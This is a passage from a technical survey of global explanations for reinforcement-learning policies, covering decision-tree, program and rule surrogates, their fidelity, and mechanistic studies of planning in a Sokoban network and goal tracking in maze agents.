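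Image classifiers offer some evidence against the "if" half of the hypothesis. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine models, and found that units were no more interpretable in models trained on 400 million images than in models trained on about 1 million. The hypothesis only requires training that is "diverse enough", though, and a million images may be enough. In the two models trained on the larger dataset, later layers were also more readable than early ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the same designs trained on fewer images.

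A toy experiment suggests why memorised features can be readable. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained tiny networks to compress lists of 10,000 numbers, nearly all zero, into 2 numbers and then restore them. With few training examples, the 10,000 features looked jumbled inside the network, but the examples themselves formed a neat polygon, each in its own direction. With many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the others. In between, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear pattern. So a network that memorises may look unreadable only because the reader is looking for features when it has stored examples. The CoinRun dip resembles the intermediate case, but it rests on one rating and may not be real.

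In a comment published with the paper, independent researcher Adam Jermyn reports that general features appeared in the toy networks once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training data. A similar figure for what counts as "diverse enough" in a game would be useful, but his rule already held less neatly in slightly larger networks.

Hilton and colleagues called their hypothesis "highly unproven" in 2020. As a whole it still is, since nobody seems to have repeated their ratings with more raters or in other games. The robots and the toy networks now provide somewhat more support for the idea that varied training produces more general features. The idea that people can read only general features looks weaker, because it seems to depend on what the raters count as readable. For a global explanation, a feature's generality matters more than its readability, since a clear feature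 that marks one training level explains the policy only on that level.

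## Summarising the policy as a tree, a program or a set of clips

A list of features, however general, doesn't tell a reader what the agent will do. To describe its behaviour, researchers often fit a surrogate model, a simpler, more readable model that imitates the network. The surrogate can be a decision tree, a short program, a state machine or a set of logical rules. Alternatively, researchers show people selected clips of the agent at work and let the viewers form their own description of the policy.

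Some researchers want a surrogate that plays well enough to replace the network, and others want one that explains the network. A high score is not enough to recommend a surrogate as an explanation, because it should predict what the network does, including its mistakes.

### Fidelity in the corridor

As a formula, the fidelity of a surrogate g to a policy π, over a distribution d of states, is

F(g, π) = Σ d(s) · 1[g(s) = π(s)], summed over all states s,

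where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two choose the same action and 0 if they don't. The result depends on d as much as on g. In the seven-cell corridor, suppose the agent really does seek the coin and someone explains it as "always go right". The table gives the fidelity of that explanation over four sets of states, with every state in a set counting equally.

| States | Correct predictions | Fidelity |
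|---|---|---|
| The training path | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Every position with the coin in cell 7 | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Every placement of agent and coin | 21 of 42 | 50% |
| Placements with the coin on the agent's left | 0 of 21 | 0% |

All four rows use the same explanation and the same policy. The explanation gets the agent's aim wrong, but it would have a fidelity of 95 per cent on a test set that draws 90 per cent of its states from the training path and the rest from all 42 placements. A reader could take that score to mean that the explanation is good and has only minor errors.

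A surrogate fitted to training trajectories has this problem however well it fits them. All three states on the training path are labelled "right", so a decision-tree learner returns a tree with no tests that always outputs "right". It returns the same tree for the coin-seeking policy, the "always go right" policy and the lookup table.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, usually on one number each, that ends in an action. Each test and each final action counts as a node. The obvious way to get one is to record the network's play and fit a tree to the record, but the tree will make small errors, and these take it to situations that the record doesn't contain. An older method, DAgger, deals with this by asking the network what it would have done in the states that the imitator reached. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning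 via Policy Extraction*, built their method VIPER on the same idea:

1. Play a batch of runs. The network plays the first batch, and the latest tree plays every later one.
2. Label each state in those runs with the action that the network would choose there.
3. Add the labelled states to all the earlier ones.
4. Draw a training sample in which each state appears in proportion to its weight, w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over the actions.
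5. Fit a new tree to the sample and go back to step 1. At the end, keep the tree that did best in validation.

The weight is how much the worst possible mistake in a state would reduce the expected return. If the network's Q-values at the edge of a cliff are 10, 9 and −20, and it takes the best action, the weight is 30. On open ground, with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8, the weight is 0.2. The tree therefore learns from the cliff edge 150 times as often. For networks that output action probabilities and have no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

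| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong, with a wall for an opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The weighting evidently helps, since DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. VIPER reached 20 points with 127 nodes but needed six times as many to reach the perfect 21.

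Trees of this kind are useful for proving how a policy will behave. Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that a computer could check. In toy Pong, a standard solver searched every starting state they had allowed in under five seconds and found one where the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and may miss. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

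*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always extract the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that nobody can work through a deep tree in their head. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that the trees are larger than they need to be for their performance. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), if a tree fits the expert poorly, the resulting policy also performs poorly.

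Bastani and colleagues report reward and tree size but not how often the tree and the network choose the same action, which is the bigger gap for an explanation. The two can earn equal rewards and still act differently. In toy Pong, both scored a perfect 250 over 50 runs, yet only the tree had the fault.

They also prove that agreement and reward can rank two policies in opposite orders. For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long row of cells, with a side door to the top prize near the left end and a prize almost as large at the right end. The network goes left and takes the door. "Always go left" agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, but it walks past the door and earns nothing. "Always go right" agrees with it almost nowhere but earns nearly the maximum. VIPER's weighting is designed to prefer "always go right", which is sensible if the policy is meant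 to replace the network but terrible if it is meant to explain it. "Always go left" isn't a good explanation either, since it omits taking the door, which the whole strategy depends on. It makes sense to report both agreement and reward.

VIPER's loop collects some off-policy states because the tree strays from the network's path, but it can't collect unreachable ones, since every run begins from a training start. In the corridor, the first tree chooses "right" everywhere, plays perfectly and visits the same three states as the network, so later rounds add nothing new.

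The Atari Pong tree is also limited by its inputs. The network took the screen as input, but the tree received only the ball's position and velocity and the movement of the player's own paddle, with nothing about the opponent's paddle. If this network relied on the opponent's paddle, as the Pong agents of Blüml and colleagues apparently did, no tree built from these inputs could show it. The tree would still score 21, and its rules would give the reassuring impression that the network played by moving to meet the ball.

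### Programs

A program can express things that are clumsy in a tree, such as sums over recent readings. Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In their method, a person first writes a sketch, a grammar that limits the form of the program. The sketch for TORCS allowed if-then-else choices between PID controllers, which are standard engineering devices that correct an error according to its present size, its recent total and its rate of change.

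Their search starts from a trained network. It looks for a program whose outputs are close to the network's on a stored set of sensor histories, trying short templates first and tuning the numbers in each. Then the program drives a lap, the network supplies the action it would have taken at each point, and these new cases join the stored set. The search ends when the program's reward stops improving. Here is one result, the program for the accelerator, in ordinary notation:

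- If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, set the target engine speed to 0.44. Otherwise set it to 0.40.
- Accelerate by 3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of recent errors) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed).

This program uses two of the car's 29 sensors. A reader can see that it controls the engine to keep its speed steady. The first test may be puzzling, because the track is 2 units wide on this scale and the car can hardly spend much time within a thousandth of a unit of the centre.

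The search depended on every part of the design. Without the sketch, or without the cases from the program's own laps, it found no program within twelve hours that could finish the race. Without a network to imitate, it found one only for the easier of two tracks, and that program took twice as long per lap.

On its training track, the network lapped in 54 seconds and the program in just over 61. Verma and colleagues then tested both on four tracks that neither had driven. The network crashed on all four, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, while the program finished every race. The program therefore failed as an explanation of the network on those tracks, because it predicts a completed lap where the network crashes. The more a surrogate outdoes the original policy at generalising, the worse it explains that policy on new levels. The result is often cited as an argument for programs, and it is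 a good one for someone who needs a driver rather than an explanation of the network.

A program that generalises may do so for reasons other than being a program. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that Verma's programs generalised because they drove slowly. They trained new networks with a reward that gave speed half its previous weight. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete laps of the easier track, and 76 and 69 per cent of those 13 succeeded on the two matching test tracks. Only 4 of 15 learned to complete laps of the harder track, but all four transferred. The low success rates in training are a weakness of the method, but the result shows that a network can transfer in this simulator if its reward encourages careful driving.

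Their second example, in the grid world Karel, compares networks with different inputs. A network that saw the whole grid always escaped small mazes but never 100 by 100 ones. A simpler network that saw only the neighbouring cells and its own last action always escaped both. It could learn something like "follow the right-hand wall", and it had no view of the whole maze to memorise. The programs in earlier comparisons had always had such narrow inputs, so part of the apparent advantage of readable policies came from seeing less.

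Language models can now write the programs. Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch, a system that repeatedly asks a language model for improved code and keeps what scores well, with the model Qwen 2.5-Coder. They tested it on mazes with few walls, where wall-following doesn't work. After 21 rounds, the system wrote breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores all nearby cells before more distant ones. This program solved both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 mazes, while networks trained by reinforcement learning averaged about 0.1 out of 1 on both sizes. The result comes from a single run, and breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. The program is also a new policy, not an explanation of a trained one. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* mentions other work that uses language models to explain learned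 policies. Those explanations need to be checked for fidelity just as trees do, perhaps more urgently, because a language model will write a fluent account of a policy whether or not the account is right.

### State machines and graphs of abstract states

A tree like VIPER's looks only at the current state, so it can't describe a policy that remembers. A finite-state machine can. It has a small number of modes, an action for each, and conditions for switching between them. Rajabpour and colleagues describe one, following work by Inala and colleagues (2020), that gets a car out of a tight parking space:

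- Drive forward while steering left.
- When the car in front is no more than 0.30 away, switch to reversing while steering right.
- Alternate between the two until the car has cleared the one in front, then straighten up.

This is about as readable as a policy can be, but it is hard to learn. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 machines and 15 DQNs on this task and tested them with tighter spaces. The machines solved 26 per cent of training cases and 16 per cent of test cases, while the DQNs solved 86 per cent and 18 per cent. Two of the machines solved all 100 test cases, which no DQN did.

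Inala's machines learn the task themselves, whereas *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Greydanus and Fern, 2018) explains an existing network. It compresses the memory of a trained policy into a limited set of discrete codes, each of which can then serve as a state of the machine.

Other methods group situations. *Graying the Black Box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) uses t-SNE to plot a DQN's internal activity in two dimensions and looks for clusters. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) draws a policy as a graph of abstract states, with arrows for the likely moves between them. Such a graph shows how a run unfolds, which a list of rules does not. For the coin-seeking policy, a good graph would have one abstract state for "coin on the right" and another for "coin on the left". But a graph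 drawn from training runs would have only the first, so nobody could tell from it that the coin mattered.

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, argue that clustering methods typically offer no formal way to check how closely their summaries match the policy or whether the summaries hold in unseen situations, because they often come from a limited set of trajectories or features.

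### Clips of important moments

An hour of video is a summary of nothing, so the question with clips is which moments to keep. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each state by

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the difference between the best and the worst action available. The states with the highest scores go into the summary. For an agent that always takes its best action, V(s) equals the highest Q-value, so this is exactly the weight that VIPER gives a state. Both methods concentrate on the moments when a wrong action would cost the most. A summary of states that are important but too much alike would waste the viewer's time, so such methods also look for variety.

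Clips need no surrogate or list of features, and they show only behaviour that really happened, but viewers must generalise from them on their own. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, accurate Q-values give the coin-seeking agent scores of 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19 in cells 4, 5 and 6. The highest-scoring clip shows the last step, in which the agent walks onto the coin. Most people would correctly conclude from this clip that the agent is seeking the coin.

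For the lookup table, the scores are 0.81, 0.17 and 0.19. Cell 4 stands out because a step to the left would strand the agent in cell 3 for good. So the score contains a sign of memorisation, but the clip doesn't, because it only shows the agent stepping right from cell 4, as a coin-seeker would. The score is only this informative if the Q-values are accurate, and they may not be for a move that the agent never tried in training.

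Several user studies have tested whether people understand an agent better after watching clips, and some added saliency maps to show what the agent was responding to. The maps had mixed results, and later researchers paired clips with reward decomposition instead. Veronese and colleagues object that methods of this kind are evaluated only through user studies. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people to predict the agent's next action in situations they haven't seen, then scoring the answers against what the agent does. This measures how accurately viewers understand the policy, and the choice of test situations matters as much as it does for a tree.

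### Policies from Shapley values

Newer methods try to build a global summary out of many local explanations. SILVER, by Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the result of a team effort among its members. Here the members are the features of a state, and the result is the policy's action. If v(C) is the policy's average output when only the features in the set C are known, feature i receives

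φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C with i) − v(C)], summed over all sets C that leave out i.

The Shapley value of feature i is the average difference that learning feature i makes, over all the orders in which someone could learn the n features. SILVER computes these values for many states and sorts the states into clusters, one for each action. It then finds points on the border between clusters and fits a simple formula to that border. Li and colleagues report that the resulting policies performed as well as the originals in two classic control tasks, with three training algorithms, and were more stable.

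The average in v(C) runs over the states that the policy itself visits, which is a problem when checking for memorisation. Take the coin-seeking policy and count "right" as 1 and "left" as −1. On the training path the action is always 1, whichever features are known, so the Shapley values of the agent's cell and the coin's cell are both 0, and neither feature appears to matter. If the average runs over all 42 placements instead, the same policy in the same state, with the agent in cell 4 and the coin in cell 7, gives 0 for the agent's cell and 1 for the coin's.

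The classic control tasks in the original SILVER have a few named variables and only two actions. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to two Atari games, Ms Pac-Man and Road Runner. With many actions, the nearest cluster no longer reliably shows which action a border state belongs to, so they label each border state with the action the network chooses. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the labelled states.

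The result is hard to interpret because a convolutional network first compresses the screen into 16 unnamed numbers. The Ms Pac-Man tree for one agent, for example, starts by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. A person can follow the branches but cannot tell how any of them relates to ghosts or pellets, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. There are also few data, because nine actions make 36 pairs and each pair has one border state, so only 36 states represent the whole game. The linear regression predicts the action's number, rounding 6.37 down to action 6, even though the numbers are only labels.

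In fidelity tests over 100 episodes of the same games, the logistic regression for one Ms Pac-Man agent agreed with the agent 82.9 per cent of the time but played badly. The tree for a Road Runner agent agreed only 54.7 per cent of the time but scored higher than the agent did. This is a real-game version of the earlier example of the row of cells with a side door. The tree may be a useful player, but it doesn't explain the agent, because it disagrees with it nearly half the time.

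Qian and colleagues also designed a study with 30 participants who had training in reinforcement learning. Each participant received the tree and some game states, and had to work out the action for each state. An answer counts as correct if it matches the tree's output. The study therefore tests whether people can follow the tree, and participants could get every answer right even if the tree misrepresented the policy.

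### Logical rules

Veronese and colleagues write the policy as logical rules. Someone first defines the predicates, or basic statements, such as "a wanted shelf lies to the north at distance d". A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the agent's recorded actions. In one of their tasks, two robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and a typical rule is "go forward if you are carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north".

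Even rules like this need careful reading. The paper explains another rule as "load when you are one cell directly below a wanted shelf", but the rule as printed requires a wanted shelf at distance zero both to the east and to the south. The vocabulary also limits what the rules can reveal, as in VIPER's Pong. If the robots relied on a detail that no predicate mentions, the rules could not include it.

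Their main measure is the activation rate. For an action a, it is

α(a) = (times the agent took a and the rules implied a) / (times the agent took a).

The activation rate measures recall, not fidelity, because it doesn't penalise rules for permitting actions the agent wouldn't take. A set of rules that permits every action in every state would have an activation rate of 100 per cent for each action. In the warehouse, the rate for the whole set of rules rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent. This figure is hard to interpret because Veronese and colleagues define the whole-set rate as a sum over actions, which could exceed 100 per cent, but it doesn't suggest a close match between the rules and the policy.

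The paper is distinctive in testing its rules in new settings. The rules were learned in a small warehouse with 32 shelves, then compared with agents' actions in harder and larger warehouses with up to 80 shelves. The activation rate generally fell, most of all in the larger warehouses, but it stayed fairly high for loading a shelf. The rule for loading is therefore a better candidate for a general claim than the rules for turning, which tests in the training warehouse alone could not have shown. In a second task, where two agents guard a landmark from a third, the rate changed less between easier and harder versions.

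The table shows what each group of researchers compared, and where.

| Work | What they measured | In which states |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | reward and tree size | the training task |
| Verma and colleagues | lap time and reward | training tracks and unseen tracks |
| Qian and colleagues | reward and agreement on actions | the training games |
| Veronese and colleagues | recall of the agents' actions | training and changed environments |

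None of the four gives results for fidelity in the full sense, meaning agreement on actions, in situations outside the training environment. Measuring it would take little effort, since it doesn't require playing games to the end. One could take states from held-out levels or edited games, give each to both the tree and the network, and count how often they choose the same action. The result should be compared with that of a constant guess, as with the i-DQN's pictures.

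### When the policy has memorised

If the method is sound and the policy has simply memorised its training levels, a faithful summary can take two forms, and readers may find neither satisfying.

A summary of a policy that has memorised its training may be enormous. Zhang and colleagues' maze agents memorised the results of thousands of coin flips, which no short rule could reproduce, so a summary that predicts which objects those agents collect in training has to list the results, more or less.

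A summary may instead be short but wrong outside the training levels. For example, the rule about good objects, bad objects and the key described the agent trained on ten mazes only in those ten. The shorter and more natural a rule is, the more readily people will apply it to new mazes.

A tree's size does not show whether the policy has memorised its training. The half-cheetah tree needed 9,757 nodes, probably because a tree can only approximate smooth movements in steps. In the corridor, the memorised policy can even have the smaller tree. Fitted over all 42 placements, a tree for the lookup table needs three final actions: stay in cells 1 to 3, go right in cells 4 to 6, stay in cell 7. A tree for the coin-seeking policy needs at least six if each test looks at either the agent's cell or the coin's, because the action depends on which of the two numbers is larger. If the tree is also given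 the distance from agent to coin, it needs only one test.

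## Recovering the algorithm inside the network

A surrogate can match a policy's actions on every state checked and still work in a completely different way. Mechanistic interpretability research seeks a more demanding kind of global explanation, one that describes the computation the network itself performs. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes the strongest form of this research as finding the causal mechanisms that determine a model's output, and notes that there has been relatively little interpretability work for robots. Researchers test such a description by changing the network's activity or weights and checking whether behaviour changes as the description predicts. Hilton and colleagues did this for single features when they blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws. In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have recovered a large part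 of an algorithm.

### Sokoban and a network shaped like its board

In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Playing well therefore requires looking ahead. The levels come from a generator, and the usual training set has 900,000.

The agent is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free, meaning it has no built-in simulator of the game and learns from reward alone. The version in these studies has three convolutional layers with memory. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square of the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each pass through the three layers is called a tick. Its memory carries over to the next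 move, so a computation can continue while the agent plays.

The DRC solves more levels if it has to wait before its first move. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, six waiting steps raise the success rate by 4.7 per cent. The network must be computing something useful while it waits, but its behaviour doesn't show what it is.

### Reading a plan with linear probes

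Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the network stores a plan. They looked for two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never";
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both facts concern the future, so the correct labels are known only once a run has ended. The researchers recorded 3,000 runs and labelled every square at every move by what the agent went on to do. They then trained a linear probe on g, the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square:

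score for class k = w_k · g

The probe has five classes (four directions and "never"), each with 32 weights, and predicts the class with the highest score. A probe with 160 weights can hardly work out a Sokoban plan by itself, but it might guess well from obvious clues on the board, so Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the raw board instead of the network's activity. These did far worse on 1,000 runs from a separate set of levels. Giving a probe the surrounding 3 by 3 patch of the network's activity barely improved its predictions, so the network evidently stores its plan for a square at that square.

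The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. From tick to tick, paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target. That push would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side of the box where it needed to push next. Over the following ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked.

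Such examples come from hand-made levels, so they don't show how often this happens. To measure the effect, the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves in 1,000 runs, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over those ticks, so the plan was getting closer to what the agent would later do even though the board wasn't changing.

### Writing in a different plan

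Bush and colleagues then tested whether the stored plan guides the agent, by writing a different one into the network. To make it represent a square as class k, they added the probe's weights to the activity there:

g ← g + w_k

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent choose the long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent itself in 200 levels and for a box in another 200, with each set made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, the researchers repeated the edits with random vectors of similar length.

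| Route to change | Layer | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors did surprisingly well in most rows, and for the agent's route their success varied greatly between random sets. Any disturbance on the short route may sometimes divert the agent. The last row is therefore the clearest result, because the random vectors almost always failed there.

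These levels were simple. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a harder test, on a separately trained DRC and levels from the most difficult set. Edits to a box's direction worked in 49.3 per cent of cases, and edits to the agent's direction in only 7.1 per cent. Many of the box edits failed because they required a push that would have made the level unsolvable. Counting an edit as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked raised the figures to 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. When the researchers stopped editing partway through a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The stored plan clearly affects behaviour, but the network keeps revising it.

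### Channels that store planned moves

A probe shows what a network stores but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how a network computes its plan. They found that single channels hold the plan, so they didn't need probes. One channel, for example, is active on squares from which a box will move right. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

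| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future moves of boxes | 20 |
| Future moves of the agent | 10 |
| Moves in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

They call the 59 channels in the first three rows path channels. Each direction has several, partly because different channels cover different periods. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term ones cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over.

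To check this grouping, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

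Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels at 10,000 points in the agent's play to make it take a different move. Edits to the box channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, only slightly more than the 82.5 per cent for the earlier probes. Edits to the agent channels worked in 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probes. They think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

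### How a plan grows and retreats

Because the plan is in individual channels, the researchers could read how it develops from the weights between them. These weights form filters, or kernels. The process has five parts, which overlap in time:

1. Some kernels detect the boxes, the targets and the agent, and activate the path channels on a few squares beside them.
2. Extension kernels pass this activity on, one square at a time. In a channel for moves to the right, one kernel extends a path rightwards from a box and another extends it leftwards from a target. Weaker kernels connect channels for different directions, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.
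3. Walls and targets produce negative activity, which stops a path from running past them.
4. If a path hits a dead end, the extension kernels pass the negative activity back along it. This erases the last few squares and lets another route take over.
5. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

The extension kernels contain part of a model of the game, since they encode which square a move leads to. The network learned this from reward alone.

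Taufeeque and colleagues tested the fourth part on a 20 by 20 level where the path growing back from the target runs into a dead end. When they made the negative activity at the wall positive, the path didn't retreat, and the finished plan went through the wall. They then repeated the edit at moments, taken from 512 levels, when part of a plan had faded sharply beside a square with negative activity. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. They suggest that negative activity in short-term channels has other uses, such as deciding between competing directions.

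That competition also bears on a disagreement about whether the network searches, meaning that it compares several plans and chooses the best. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* concluded with low confidence that it doesn't, because the study found no sign that the network holds several plans at once or gives each a value. In a level with two equally good routes, the later study found that plans for both were active at first, until one became slightly stronger and suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Whether this is search depends on whether the strength of a path's activity counts as an evaluation of the path. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it does, though they acknowledge that it doesn't measure discounted reward.

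The agent ordinarily takes short routes because they are complete sooner, and nothing in the mechanism measures length. The account therefore also predicts that a long route's length won't count against it if it starts as close to completion as a short one, which nobody would guess from watching the agent. To check this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares to go and the short one had two, it chose the short one.

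### Making plans travel further

The DRC trained only on 10 by 10 boards. Its output layer works only at that size, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe to run the network on larger boards. The network then solved the 20 by 20 level with the dead end, but failed on the 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions because activity in the path channels faded with distance and the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

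Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2. The plan then extended further, and the network solved the 40 by 40 version. The same change raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. (The main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

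A simplified calculation shows why the factor matters so much. If each extension passes on 0.8 of the activity, about 4 per cent (0.8¹⁵) is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises this to 0.96 per square, which leaves 54 per cent. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so the activity grows with every square, and a wrong path may become too strong to erase. The real network limits its activity in ways that this calculation omits, but it did become unable to backtrack at 1.4.

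This is strong evidence that fading caused the failure, but weaker evidence for the rest of the account. If only the extension kernels between path channels mattered, scaling the path channels' kernels should have been enough, but it didn't work as well as the broader change.

### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues say their account of the DRC is partial. Besides leaving 21 channels unlabelled, they can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. They also can't explain why a small, seemingly irrelevant change, such as moving the agent one square, sometimes makes the network choose a worse plan. Sensitivity to irrelevant details is a typical sign of memorisation, so it would be useful to know what causes it here.

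The labels are also approximate. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the positions of objects and the moves that followed. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 66 per cent for the box channels, 51 per cent for the agent channels and 40 per cent for the unlabelled ones. They consider these figures lower bounds, because a simple regression can't represent details such as plans the network evaluated and discarded.

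They also don't report a fidelity for the account as a whole. To get one, someone would have to write the five parts as a separate program, run it on many levels, and count how often it chose the same move as the network. Without that number, we can't compare the account with a decision tree on the same scale, even though it explains much more about how the network works.

The result doesn't depend on a single training run. Four more DRCs, trained from different random starts, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most had the same pattern of competition between directions.

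### A maze network with more than one goal

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

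The researchers tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separate at some square. They used the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the separation point to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the distances avoided about 38 per cent of that guess's errors. The straight-line distance made a difference even after accounting for the number of steps, although the best policy would ignore it because of the walls. The mouse seems to be more attracted to cheese that looks close.

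Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers each. They found 11 channels whose activity follows the position of the cheese. To test them, they replaced the activity in these channels with that from a different maze. The most probable action at the separation point changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

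Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the mouse somewhere else. To measure this control, the researchers used the average probability of each correct action on the direct path to a chosen square:

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Taking the t-th root keeps long paths comparable with short ones. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing a single channel gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese to the chosen square worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Control was weaker for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

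Another experiment measured the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner attracted the mouse when added but did nothing when subtracted, so neither vector could both strengthen and weaken a goal.

The 11 channels may simply record where the cheese is, although the paper describes them as representations of a goal. In several mazes, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from view. This is to be expected if the vector carried the cheese's location and later layers produced the tendency to go there. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer, where many channels indicate a direction to move. Those directions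 lead to the cheese when it is in its training region, but often lead to the top right when it is elsewhere. The best available account is therefore that the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Researchers have traced only part of the computation that determines which it does.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, extends this work to Heist. In this game, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to unlock the way to a gem. Even with all the locks removed, the agent went for the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time. The same channels served all the targets at different strengths, and sparse autoencoders didn't separate the targets. Negative activity marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and faded as it collected each object. When the researchers set this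 activity to zero in all but one arm of a cross-shaped maze, the agent always went to the remaining arm.

Adding a constant to a whole layer's activity could also redirect the agent, in one case to the green key 94 per cent of the time, but it was hard to predict which key a given constant would lead to. The edits to zero are better evidence for the mechanism, because zero is within the normal range of activity and many of the other edits pushed activity outside it. The study covers one small network, mostly at one point in its training.

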